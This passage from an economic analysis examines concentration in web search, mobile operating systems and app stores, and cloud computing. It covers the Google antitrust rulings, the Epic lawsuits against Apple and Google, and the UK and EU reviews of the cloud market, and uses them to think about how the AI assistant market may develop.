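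From 2002, Google ranked its text ads by the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the expected click rate. An ad with a $1 bid and a 1 percent click rate is worth $10 per thousand searches. An ad with a 50-cent bid and a 4 percent click rate is worth $20, so it appears higher. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. That paid for more computers and engineers, and a larger audience attracted more advertisers, which raised the revenue from each search. Rivals had to match this spending with less revenue, a problem that resembles the escalation of fixed costs Sutton described.

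Paid defaults were a third cause, which overlapped with the second. Google was the default search engine in Firefox from 2004 and also supplied the search box in Apple's Safari browser. Its own browser, Chrome, and the first phone running its Android system came out in 2008. The payments grew as people used phones more. Hu and colleagues cite estimates of $12 billion a year to Apple and $450 million a year to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

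Phone defaults cannot explain Google's rise, because it already had 80 percent of US searches in 2009, when smartphones were still new. They may well explain part of its later growth and its hold on the market since. The effect of browser defaults is harder to separate from that of search quality, because Google was acquiring those defaults while its share was climbing.

An observer in 2001 could have seen that Google ranked results better, which pointed towards a Google lead, and that users could switch easily, which suggested that any lead would be fragile. The scale of the advertising business became public only in April 2004, when Google filed to sell shares, and the full cost of the defaults emerged through litigation two decades after the company's founding. So when a forecast would have been most useful, forecasters lacked much of the information that now makes the outcome look predictable.

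### The 2024 ruling

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and on August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine through skilled engineering and shrewd decisions, and asked whether its contracts had then kept rivals from competing.

Mehta defined one US market for general search services, meaning engines that answer any kind of query from across the web, and another for the text advertisements that appear beside their results. He found that Google had monopoly power in both, but not in a broader market for all search advertising, including Amazon's.

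About half of all US queries went through default placements that Google's contracts covered, such as the search bar in Safari. Another 20 percent or so came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. Google paid $26.3 billion for placements in 2021. Its search advertising brought in $162 billion in 2022, according to Hu and colleagues.

Mehta took Microsoft's Edge browser as evidence that defaults matter. Bing is the default on Edge and handled about 80 percent of searches there, compared with 6 percent across the whole market. The contrast somewhat overstates the effect of defaults, since people who strongly prefer Google are likely to replace Edge with Chrome.

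Search engines improve by using data on what people type and which results they click. The opinion also found that Google collected as much of this data in 13 months as Bing did in 17.5 years. The gap was widest for rare queries. In a comparison of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, 93 percent had appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Mehta concluded that the defaults had denied rivals the data they needed to improve.

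Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the part of Mehta's 2025 remedies that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states in the case want an outright ban on paying for defaults. Without one, they argue, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google answers that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).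 As of early December, the finding stands, but a higher court could still overturn it.

### Google's account and the value of query data

Google attributes its market share to quality. Page argued in 2012 that competition was "only a click away", and Hal Varian, the company's chief economist, argued in 2015 that the returns to more data were modest. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both claims. In its field experiment on the first, most people preferred Google to Bing, though partly because they had little experience of Bing.

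For the second, they used Bing's internal logs to measure how results for new queries improved as Bing served more of them and collected more data. They measured improvement by the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click on a result. This rate rose with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each doubling added the same amount. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. If Google has about sixteen times as much data, as Mehta's comparison of 13 months with 17.5 years implies, that is four doublings, and each would add about a third of a percentage point.

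This fits poorly with the weight Mehta gave to scale, although the two findings measure different things. The court's figures show how much more data Google has, while Allcott and colleagues estimate how much that data would help a rival. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions. It also leaves out other advantages of size, such as the cost of indexing the web. Microsoft supplied the logs for the research, and one of the economists, Matthew Gentzkow, has done litigation consulting for Google. On present evidence, data feedback in search is real but too weak to explain a 90 percent share by itself.

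Quality alone doesn't easily explain Google's lasting dominance either, though it fits the company's early rise much better. Google's internal experiments, which Mehta cited, indicated that the company could make its results considerably worse without losing much revenue. If users switched search engines easily, worse results should have reduced revenue substantially.

### Whether specialised search belongs in the market

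Google also disputes how the market is defined. It argues that its competitors include every specialised search service, because people look for flights on Kayak, restaurants on OpenTable and products on Amazon. Counting all those searches would reduce Google's market share.

Hu and colleagues ran the calculation on their panel. They treated any website with a search function as a search engine, sorted searches into subject segments such as shopping, health and news, and examined the 30 largest segments, which held 94.1 percent of all searches. Google's products received more than half the searches in 21 of the 30. They then grouped searches into sessions separated by gaps of 30 minutes and found that more than half of sessions began on a Google product in 24 segments. So in at least three segments, people usually started at Google but did most of their searching elsewhere.

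Hu and colleagues conclude that people do not treat Google and specialised services as substitutes, and that Google acts as a gatekeeper to those services. The session data support the second point better than the first. Someone who types "Expedia" into Google and clicks through has used Google to navigate, and might have reached Expedia just as easily without it. The panel data also favoured Google in some ways, because volunteers were slightly more likely than others to trust it and use it daily, searches inside Gmail and YouTube counted as Google's, and the browser software could not record people opening the Amazon app on a phone. Google lacked a majority in nine segments, so its position varies by subject.

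An AI assistant's market share will also depend on how the market is defined. A general assistant that handles most people's errands could have a large share of a market limited to general assistants, but a modest share of one that also includes every shop's own agent.

### High concentration without a strong network effect

Search appears to have weak network effects, yet it became more concentrated than mobile operating systems, app stores or cloud computing, where at least two large firms have survived. One person's search results do not become more useful because a friend also uses Google. Advertisers follow users, but few people choose a search engine for its advertisements. One user's queries can help improve another's results, but the Bing estimates suggest that this effect is weak.

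The two-platform model shows how this can happen. With no network effect, a platform that is better by 0.2 gets 60 percent of users when the strength of taste, t, is 1, and 90 percent when t is 0.25. Web search is probably close to the second case, because most people who type the name of a bank or an illness want much the same results. Google did less well where users' needs differed by language and country. Yandex leads in Russia and Baidu leads in China, though government policy played a large part in China.

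Price competition did little to restrain the leader. Search is free, so a rival can undercut the leader only by paying users. Microsoft tried this with a cashback scheme from 2008 to 2010, but it made no lasting difference. Defaults also led people to compare search engines less often.

A forecaster who ranked markets by the strength of their network effects would have expected search to stay more divided than mobile operating systems. That forecast would have been wrong because strong network effects can concentrate a market, but a market can also concentrate without them. Theories of tipping remain useful for markets where users or sellers attract one another, but weak network effects among assistants would be poor evidence that the market will stay open. Forecasters would learn more from whether people want the same thing from an assistant, as they mostly do from a search engine, and how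 often something prompts them to try another.

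## Case history: mobile operating systems and app stores

Mobile operating systems have the strong network effect that web search lacks. People want a phone that runs the apps they use, and developers write apps for the phones people own. Even so, two systems, Google's Android and Apple's iOS, share almost the whole world market, and neither is close to driving out the other. The same two companies run the best-known app stores. Most of the concentration in app stores comes from control of the operating systems, so app stores are not a fully separate example.

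### From Symbian to Android and iOS

When the first iPhone went on sale in mid-2007, the leading smartphone operating system was Symbian, which Nokia and several other phone makers used. It had 72.4 percent of the market and 7,888 third-party apps, according to the telecoms blog 3G4G, but six years later it had almost disappeared.

The table gives shares of worldwide smartphone sales. The research firm Gartner compiled every row but the last, including the figures for 2007 and 2008 (Gartner, 2009) and 2017 (Gartner, 2018). The last row is a Counterpoint Research estimate reported by NoypiGeeks. Gartner still counted Android as a kind of Linux in 2008, so Android's 1.7 percent share comes from a note in Fortune (2009) that Android made up a fifth of Linux sales.

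| Period | Symbian | BlackBerry | Windows | iOS | Android | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2007 | 62.3 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 5.2 | 0 | 4,220 |
| Q4 2008 | 47.1 | 19.5 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 2,920 |
| 2010 | 37.6 | 16.0 | 4.2 | 15.7 | 22.7 | 2,450 |
| 2013 | under 1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 15.6 | 78.4 | 6,400 |
| 2017 | – | – | – | 14.0 | 85.9 | 7,570 |
| Q2 2026 | – | – | – | 20 | 73 | 5,750 |

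The HHI fell by about 40 percent in three years and then more than doubled in the next three. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2010 would have predicted a divided market. The HHI was low that year because Symbian was losing share while Android and iOS were gaining it. In a young market, a falling HHI may only mean that a new leader is replacing the old one.

Similar-looking figures can also measure different things. For 2009, Fortune (2010) listed Gartner's figure of 46.9 percent alongside 38.9 percent from its competitor IDC. Gartner measured the share of phones that ran Symbian, while IDC measured the share that Nokia made, and other companies also used Symbian.

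Symbian lost its lead despite its apps, probably because few of its users cared much about them. Users had to find most apps on websites and install them by hand. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 with about 500 apps, and put the store on every iPhone with a payment account attached. The iPhone's share of sales rose from 2.7 percent in 2007 to 8.2 percent in 2008, according to Directions on Microsoft (2009). In the two-platform model, the network effect, a, was still small when Symbian led, and it grew after developers had begun to leave. A large market share gives a platform little protection while the network effect is small, and AI assistants may still be at that stage.

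Android grew faster than the iPhone, largely because Google gave it away. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, the appeal judge McKeown (2025) wrote that anyone may use and modify the software for free, and that Google licenses it to hundreds of manufacturers. Google could afford this because it earned money from search advertising and, later, app sales. Microsoft charged manufacturers a fee until 2014.

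Manufacturers could also switch operating systems without losing their brand or their retailers. Samsung and HTC both sold Windows phones in 2008, when sales of those phones were still growing, by 12.2 percent according to Windows Central's *Smartphones by the numbers*. Both companies then moved most of their effort to Android, and Microsoft's market share fell as they did. Outside China, every smartphone not made by Apple now runs Android.

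Market shares have changed much less since then. Android's worldwide share fell from 77.32 percent in July 2018 to 69.74 percent in January 2022, according to MacRumors' *Android's Vast Global Mobile Market Share Shrinks While iOS Continues to Grow* (2022). In the first nine months of 2026, Android had 68.5 percent of mobile web traffic and iOS had 31.3 percent (MobiLoud (2026), using StatCounter's data).

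### Room for two systems but not for three

Two mobile operating systems survived in large part because developers multi-homed, meaning they offered their apps on both. In a hypothetical case, an app would earn $5 million a year if every smartphone owner could use it, and a version for one operating system costs $250,000 a year to build and maintain. That version would pay for itself only if the system had at least 5 percent of the market.

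At 2013 market shares, the Android version brings in $3.9 million and the iOS version $780,000. The real iOS figure would be higher because iPhone owners spend more on apps. The developer therefore writes for both. A version for Windows Phone, Microsoft's replacement for Windows Mobile, brings in $160,000 but loses $90,000 after costs.

Once most developers write for both Android and iOS, the two systems have much the same apps. Apps then give people little reason to prefer one to the other, so price and taste determine market shares. Windows Phone users went without apps that everyone else had, so the network effect worked fully against that system. Multi-homing by developers protected the second-largest system from the largest, but it also helped both of them exclude the third.

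Microsoft launched Windows Phone in late 2010 and spent money to try to get it over the threshold. It paid Nokia to adopt the system from 2011, agreed in 2013 to buy Nokia's phone business for about $7.2 billion, and paid developers to write apps. In the example above, covering the losses of 10,000 apps would cost Microsoft $900 million a year for as long as its share stayed below 5 percent.

Popular apps still came late or not at all. Instagram reached Windows Phone in November 2013, three years after its iPhone launch, and Snapchat never did. Google made few of its own services available and blocked a YouTube app that Microsoft had built. In 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on the Nokia purchase. Joe Belfiore, the executive in charge of Windows, wrote in 2017 that Microsoft had paid developers and written apps for them, but that too few people used the phones for most companies to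 invest. That year all systems other than Android and iOS together made up 0.1 percent of sales, so the analysts who had expected Windows Phone to reach second place were wrong.

Microsoft had other problems besides the shortage of apps. It started three years after Apple, and in 2012 it released a new version of Windows Phone that owners of existing Windows phones could not install. So it is hard to say how Windows Phone would have done with a full set of apps. But Microsoft spent the money mainly on the app shortage, which is the problem the network-effect account identifies, and did not solve it.

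### How system owners came to control the stores

Until 2024, ordinary iPhone users could not install another company's app store or download an app directly from a website. Apple therefore controlled all iPhone app distribution from the start, without having to compete for it.

Android allowed rival app stores from the beginning. One, SlideME, opened several months before Google's own store (Grush 2026, *I downloaded the first third-party app store from Google Play*). Yet in 2020 the Google Play Store accounted for 95 percent of Android app downloads in the United States and more than 80 percent worldwide, excluding China. McKeown attributed this to network effects and to several things Google did to strengthen them.

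Android's default settings blocked downloads from outside the Play Store. Users who changed the settings then had to click through as many as 14 warnings, which appeared whether or not the source was trustworthy. Epic Games began offering its game Fortnite from its own website in 2018 and found that 35 percent of people who started the download gave up after seeing the warnings. Two years later, Epic put the game on Google Play because it had decided it had no other way to reach users.

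Google's standard contract with phone makers also effectively required them to put the Play Store on the home screen. Google shared revenue with a group of favoured manufacturers on terms that left Play as the only store on their phones. It also made deals with 22 leading game developers, giving them cash and other benefits for not launching on a rival Android store. In internal discussions cited in the case, Google recognised that Amazon needed more users to attract developers and more developers to attract users, and it wanted to stop Amazon from breaking that circle.

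Google argued that its store was the first large one on Android and would have had network effects anyway. The appeals court did not dismiss this, but held that being first did not entitle Google to magnify its advantage by unlawful means. The judges needed to find only a significant causal connection, so they had no reason to work out how much of the 95 percent Google would have had without the warnings and contracts. The warnings alone cannot explain the 95 percent, since most people who began to download Fortnite got past them. A larger number presumably never looked beyond the store already on their phones.

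### Commissions and the two Epic cases

Apple has taken 30 percent of most payments for apps and for digital goods inside them since the App Store opened, and Google matched that rate. Both later cut it to 15 percent for some developers. Google did so seven months after Epic sued.

Other stores charged less. Amazon's Android store had the same official rate, but after discounts it collected 18.1 percent, according to the Apple ruling, as quoted in TweakTown's *Apple's 30% App Store commission is 'supracompetitive,' court declares*. Epic's store charges 12 percent. Lebsock (2024), a lawyer who represents app developers, told South Korea's National Assembly that Epic still earned about 5 percent of the purchase price in profit at that rate. These stores gained little market share despite their lower commissions, and Amazon closed its store for Android phones in August 2025.

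In August 2020 Epic put hidden code into Fortnite that let players pay the company directly. Apple and Google removed the game the same day, and Epic sued both. Although Android is more open than iOS, Google fared worse in court than Apple.

Epic's case against Apple depended on how the court defined the market. Epic argued that Apple had a monopoly over its own phones, while Apple argued that it competed with every seller of video games. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021) rejected both definitions and chose digital mobile gaming transactions, where Apple had a share of more than 55 percent. The court found that this share and Apple's "extraordinarily high" profit margins were not enough to prove an illegal monopoly on the evidence Epic had brought. But it held that Apple broke California law by forbidding developers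 to tell customers about other ways to pay.

Google's case went to a jury, which found in December 2023 that Google had unlawfully monopolised two narrower markets, Android app distribution and Android in-app billing. Google argued that Epic was bound by the market definition from the Apple case. McKeown disagreed because the facts differed. Apple had never licensed iOS to other manufacturers or allowed rival stores on the iPhone, so it didn't need contracts to keep those stores off home screens. Google had opened Android to both, then paid other companies not to take full advantage of that.

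The two cases show that court findings can mislead a forecaster who uses them as data. Apple's position in app distribution was stronger than Google's, but a list of markets in which a court found a monopoly would include Google's store and leave out Apple's.

### What changed after the rulings

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. Apple complied but added a new charge. Developers who accepted the new terms owed €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, after the first million. The developer of a free app with 10 million such installations, who had previously paid no commission, would owe €4.5 million. Apple later said it would replace this charge with a percentage commission. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers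 about cheaper offers elsewhere.

The Digital Markets Act gave iPhone owners in the EU a choice of app stores for the first time. Several stores opened, including AltStore PAL, Epic's own store and Setapp Mobile. Setapp Mobile closed in February 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complex and changing terms. There is little sign so far that many iPhone owners have moved away from Apple's store.

The 2021 US ruling concerned payments, so Apple kept control of distribution. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2024 Apple let developers link to their own payment pages, but charged 27 percent on purchases made within seven days of a click. Card processing costs roughly another 3 percent, so most developers had nothing to gain. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in wilful contempt and barred any commission on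 such purchases. That December an appeals court upheld the contempt finding, but said a permanent ban on fees went too far.

Apple has since proposed rates of 5 to 15 percent, and Epic says the rate should be zero. Until the court approves a rate, Apple collects nothing on these purchases. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on January 11, 2027. It will consider only whether a judge can punish a company for conduct that the original order did not mention, but a win for Apple could bring back something close to the old fees.

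The remedy against Google went further. A 2024 injunction required it to carry rival stores inside the Play Store and to let them offer Play's whole catalogue of apps, except where a developer opts out. Google and Epic tried to replace these requirements with a settlement that would not have made Google carry the stores. The economist Nancy Rose advised the court that the settlement was unlikely to let rivals overcome their "long-standing network-effect disadvantage" in time (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*). The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, and the rules on rival stores took effect on July 22 (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*).

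Aptoide Games was the first store to enter, and in early November it was still the only one. Its Portuguese owner, Aptoide, claims about 25 million monthly users across its services (Popa, 2026, *Google had to open the Play Store. Lisbon got there first*). Google charges each store a yearly fee for security reviews. Popa put the fee at $5,000 in August, and Grush put it at $15,000 in November. Grush found Aptoide Games well stocked and as easy to install as any game, but "a bit redundant next to Google Play".

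That reaction points to the limit of the remedy. Catalogue sharing removes Play's app advantage, which brings the parameter a in the two-platform model close to zero between the stores. But if the newcomer offers the same apps at the same prices, its quality advantage, d, is also zero, and even a small switching cost keeps everyone where they are. A rival would need to offer something better, such as lower prices or exclusive games. The next year or two will test this, because Aptoide now has the catalogue that earlier rivals lacked. If it stays small, defaults and habit will look more important than the network effect that economists and judges emphasized.

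Outside the United States, app stores that register with Google and pay a fee can offer one-tap installation on recent Android phones from December 1, 2026, according to McNeal (2026), in *Android opens enrollment for program that brings one-tap sideloading for app stores*. Google has also begun allowing other payment methods in the Play Store in several large markets. Commissions have therefore changed faster than app stores' market shares. A 2020 forecast that "regulators will break the 30 percent rate" looks fairly accurate today, but a forecast that they would break the stores' hold on distribution does not.

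### The same software under different gatekeepers

Worldwide averages hide large differences between countries. The next table uses sales in the second quarter of 2026 from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*.

| Country | Android (percent) | iOS (percent) | HarmonyOS (percent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49 | 51 | – | 5,000 |
| India | 91 | 9 | – | 8,360 |
| China | 58 | 18 | 24 | 4,260 |

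Americans and Indians choose between the same two mobile operating systems, with mostly the same apps. Price is the obvious reason their choices differ, since Apple makes no cheap phones and Android runs on phones at every price. Apple's share also varies with the season. It had 69 percent of American phone sales in the last quarter of 2025, just after its new models came out, and 51 percent two quarters later.

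Apple's share also depends on what is measured. Worldwide, it had 20 percent of phone sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 31.3 percent of mobile web traffic that year. According to the 2021 ruling, it had over 55 percent of mobile gaming transactions.

HarmonyOS, the third system in China, belongs to the phone maker Huawei. American trade restrictions cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019. This severely hurt its sales in Europe but mattered much less in China, where those services were already unavailable. HarmonyOS at first ran Android apps, but Huawei dropped that support in 2024, once enough Chinese developers supported HarmonyOS. Its 5 percent share of world sales would barely reach the threshold in the earlier example, but Chinese developers mostly care about China, where nearly a quarter of new phones run it. A third system can therefore enter the market if it has a large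 home market, political support and a way to run the leader's apps until it has its own.

Google's Play Store does not operate in China, where Android phones use several competing app stores. Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo each put their own store on the phones they sell, and the internet company Tencent runs another. No store has a share anywhere near the 95 percent that Google had in the United States. The underlying software and the network effect between users and developers are much the same in both countries. The main difference is who decides what comes with the phone. Regulation and the strength of local internet companies also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preinstallation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that app stores naturally tend toward a single winner.

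Having more app stores has not lowered commissions in China, where the phone makers' stores have commonly taken 50 percent of the revenue from games, well above Apple's 30 percent. Each store is the usual way to reach the owners of one brand of phone, which makes it the kind of competitive bottleneck that Armstrong and Wright described. Some developers have refused the stores' terms. The makers of Genshin Impact left the game out of the Huawei and Xiaomi stores at its launch in 2020 and offered it through their own website and through TapTap, a store that takes no commission. A popular game could do without the phone makers' stores, but most developers faced higher costs in a market with five stores than in one with two.

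### One precedent or two

In each of these places, app-store shares follow from decisions made by whoever controls the phone's operating system or default store. Apple owns the iPhone's operating system and had the only store on it. Google controlled the default store on Android and had nearly all the downloads. Chinese phone makers control the default stores on their own phones and divide the downloads among themselves.

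In the United States, anyone who knew the shares of the mobile operating systems and the rules about stores could have predicted the shares of the app stores almost exactly. iOS has 51 percent of the market and Android has 49, so the HHI for operating systems is about 5,000. If iPhone and Android owners download the same number of apps on average, and Google Play still has 95 percent of Android downloads, as it did in 2020, then Apple's store has 51 percent of all downloads, Google's has 46.6 percent and all others have 2.4 percent. The HHI for app stores is then about 4,770.

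Counting both mobile operating systems and app stores as precedents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to two views, that such markets concentrate nine times in ten or that they do so half the time. Each independent case of concentration multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so four cases raise its probability from 50 to 91 percent. But if the app stores' outcome follows from that of the operating systems, it is equally likely on either view and should not change the odds. That leaves three independent cases, which raise the probability to 85 percent.

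Even a count of three independent cases is too high, because search and mobile are not fully separate. Google funded Android with search advertising revenue, and Android phones carried Google as their default search engine. Treating the two as half-dependent would move the forecast further back towards 50 percent.

App stores are more useful as evidence of whether a company that controls one layer of a market can take over the next. Apple took over app distribution by forbidding rival stores, while Google formally allowed them but favored its own through defaults, warnings and payments. In China, where neither company had control, other companies became the gatekeepers. Based on this record, a forecast for AI assistants should give more weight to who owns the layer beneath the assistant, and what that owner can legally do with it, than to how many app stores survived.

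## Case history: cloud computing

Amazon created the modern market for rented computing in 2006. Its first storage service cost 15 cents per gigabyte per month, and a few months later customers could rent a virtual server for 10 cents an hour. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that sells both, had little serious competition until Microsoft began charging for its Azure service in 2010 and Google opened its server rental service to everyone in 2013. Those three companies now receive more than 60 percent of the world's cloud spending. AWS still leads, but unlike Google in search, it has been losing share for years.

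### Shares of a fast-growing market

Cloud companies sell infrastructure (processing, storage and networking) and platform services, such as databases and tools for building applications. The research firm Gartner's figures for 2017 and 2023 cover only infrastructure. The 2025 figures, from Synergy Research Group, cover a broader range of services, so they are not directly comparable with Gartner's. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the third-quarter shares, and TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives the fourth-quarter shares.

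| Period | Market | Amazon (percent) | Microsoft (percent) | Google (percent) | Combined (percent) | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Worldwide infrastructure, Gartner | 49.4 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 65 | 2,650 |
| 2023 | Worldwide infrastructure, Gartner | 39.0 | 23.0 | 8.2 | 70 | 2,200 |
| Q3 2025 | Worldwide cloud, Synergy | 29 | 20 | 13 | 63 (rounded) | 1,450 |
| Q4 2025 | Worldwide cloud, Synergy | 28 | 21 | 14 | 63 | 1,450 |

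Between 2017 and 2023, the three companies' combined share rose by about five points, but the HHI fell by about 450 because Amazon lost share to the other two. Synergy's data follow a similar pattern. According to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025), the combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent in the two years to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's fell from over 32 percent in 2021 to just under 30.

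The trend continued in 2026. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reported that AWS had lost two points in a year and Google had gained two. That shift, from starting shares of 29 and 13 percent, lowers the HHI by 56 and leaves the combined share unchanged. CRN's total of 67 percent for the three companies that quarter probably isn't comparable with the earlier 63 percent, because its totals seem to describe a narrower market. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS' Lead Narrows* gave a total of 68 percent for a quarter in which the individual shares add up to 63.

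### Few large providers, but a shrinking leader

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published the results of a long investigation of the cloud market on July 31, 2025. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) attributes the small number of large providers mainly to the cost of entry. Data centres, networks and servers require heavy investment, most of which a failed entrant cannot recover, and larger providers have lower average costs. Customers also want a broad range of services, which a newcomer would have to build.

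The cloud market's growth has not produced more large firms. Quarterly spending rose from $68 billion to $107 billion in the two years to the third quarter of 2025, and the top three firms still gained share. This fits Sutton's account of markets in which the leaders' investment grows along with demand. CoreWeave, which rents out specialised AI chips, is a partial exception. Its quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, or about 1.3 percent of the market. But the CMA found that this kind of computing was no substitute for ordinary cloud services, and that its few customers were mostly AI developers.

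AWS lost market share because its revenue grew more slowly than the market, which can happen without losing customers. If it held 32 percent of the market in late 2023, its quarterly revenue rose from about $22 billion to $31 billion over the next two years. Quarterly spending across the market grew by $39 billion in that time, so AWS took only about a quarter of the increase.

Microsoft was well placed to win the rest because most large companies already bought Windows, Office or its database software and could add Azure to an existing contract. Cloud services also differ from one another more than search results do, and large buyers have engineers who can compare them and good reason to keep a second supplier. In the two-platform model, t is high and a is low. A bank gains little from other banks' use of AWS, apart from a larger pool of trained engineers and compatible software.

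### Switching and the use of several clouds

The CMA defined the infrastructure market as covering the UK and the European Economic Area, and published ranges instead of exact shares. In 2024, AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent, and Google had 5 to 10 percent. The low ends of these ranges imply an HHI of at least 1,825, well above the worldwide estimate. Platform services were less concentrated, with Microsoft at 20 to 30 percent, AWS at 10 to 20 percent and Google at 5 to 10 percent.

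Fewer than 1 percent of customers change provider each year. More of them multi-home, which the industry calls multi-cloud, but the share depends heavily on whether it is measured by customers or by spending. The CMA's *Appendix I* matched customer names across the records of AWS, Microsoft and Google, leaving out anyone who spent less than $1,000 a year with a provider. In 2023, 7.5 percent of customers used at least two of the three, but they accounted for 40.8 percent of all spending because mainly large companies use multi-cloud. About 2 percent of customers with bills under $10,000 did so, compared with 50 to 60 percent of those with bills over $20 million.

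Customers with two clouds typically gave 80 percent of their spending to the main one, and the largest multi-cloud customers gave their main provider about 85 percent. Multiplying the remaining 15 to 20 percent by the 40.8 percent suggests that only 6 to 8 percent of all cloud spending goes to a customer's second or third choice. The matching misses companies that appear under different names. It also cannot distinguish a company that runs one application across two clouds from one whose subsidiaries happen to use different providers.

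### Data-transfer fees and Microsoft's licences

Cloud providers charge customers an egress fee for moving data out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company stores 200,000 gigabytes and the fee is 5 cents a gigabyte. Moving all its data to another provider would incur a one-time fee of $10,000. If the company stays and sends 50,000 gigabytes a month to an application on a rival's cloud, it pays $30,000 a year. The fee is a switching cost, but it can be a bigger obstacle to using two clouds than to changing from one to the other.

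The CMA found that egress fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend. Switching is also hard because providers' features and interfaces differ and staff trained on one cloud may lack the skills for another. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to target product bundles instead. Given the other barriers the CMA found, removing the fees alone may well change little.

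Microsoft's licensing affects customers' initial choice of cloud. For some products, AWS and Google pay Microsoft more than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. In most cases, customers also cannot use licences they already own for certain products on AWS or Google. As a hypothetical example, if a server cost $200 a month on either cloud and the Windows licence added $60 on Azure and $100 on AWS, AWS would have to cut its server price by 20 percent to match Azure's total.

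Apple and Google used their control of a phone's operating system to win the app store that runs on it. Microsoft's advantage in cloud computing came instead from software that customers run on top of the cloud. Forecasters of the AI assistant market should therefore look at who owns the programs people already work in, as well as who owns the phone or the model underneath.

### The companies' objections

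Microsoft responded that the CMA's report "misses the mark again" and that the industry had "never been so dynamic and competitive", according to ITPro's *'Misses the mark': Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. It also complained that the recommendations left out Google, one of the fastest-growing providers. CISPE (2025), a trade association of European cloud companies that are all far smaller than Google, made the same complaint. AWS said the CMA had disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition" and that its proposed action was unwarranted.

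The market shares partly support the companies. Amazon's falling share and Google's rising share are hard to explain if rivals cannot win business. But the CMA also found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, which strong competition should have eroded. Both make sense if providers compete hard for new projects but much less for existing ones.

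AWS and Microsoft also cited surveys in which multi-cloud use was common. The CMA preferred customer records because people answering a survey may count their employer's private data centre as a second cloud. One unnamed provider argued that its existing customers could not be locked in, because most of the tenders it entered came from them. The CMA gave this argument little weight because most customers never hold a competitive tender.

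AWS's market share also depends on how the market is defined. Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, estimated that 36 percent of computing workloads ran in the cloud in 2025 and another 36 percent ran on companies' own premises, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. If AWS's share of cloud workloads matches its 29 percent share of cloud spending, it runs about 10 percent of all workloads. The broader market is the right one only if cloud customers would go back to their own servers when cloud prices rose.

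### What regulators did next

The group that ran the CMA's investigation recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft strategic market status, which would let the CMA write rules for each firm. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that the board chose not to open investigations into whether to give them that status for now. Both companies had offered voluntary changes for British customers, including at least 180 days of free data transfer for anyone switching even a single service, lower fees for using several clouds, and direct links to rivals' data centres.

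The CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026 because its board saw no material progress on the company's licensing. In October it proposed to designate Microsoft in that market, and it must decide by February 13, 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). A review of the cloud changes the same month found that AWS and Microsoft had dropped switching fees and begun linking their data centres to Google's. The CMA still wants customers to be able to manage logins and access more easily across clouds (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

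In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure were gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the law that opened the iPhone to other app stores. Neither service had met the Act's automatic thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that individual cloud users are hard to count because cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses.

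On June 25, 2026, the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that they were gatekeepers anyway. It confirmed this on December 8. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their leading position over nearly two decades, and proprietary features that make switching difficult. It says heavy investment in AI reinforces all three. The companies have six months to comply with rules that include continuous data portability. According to Kirkwood, few of the Act's other rules suit cloud services. A separate investigation into whether the Act can deal with the sector is still open.

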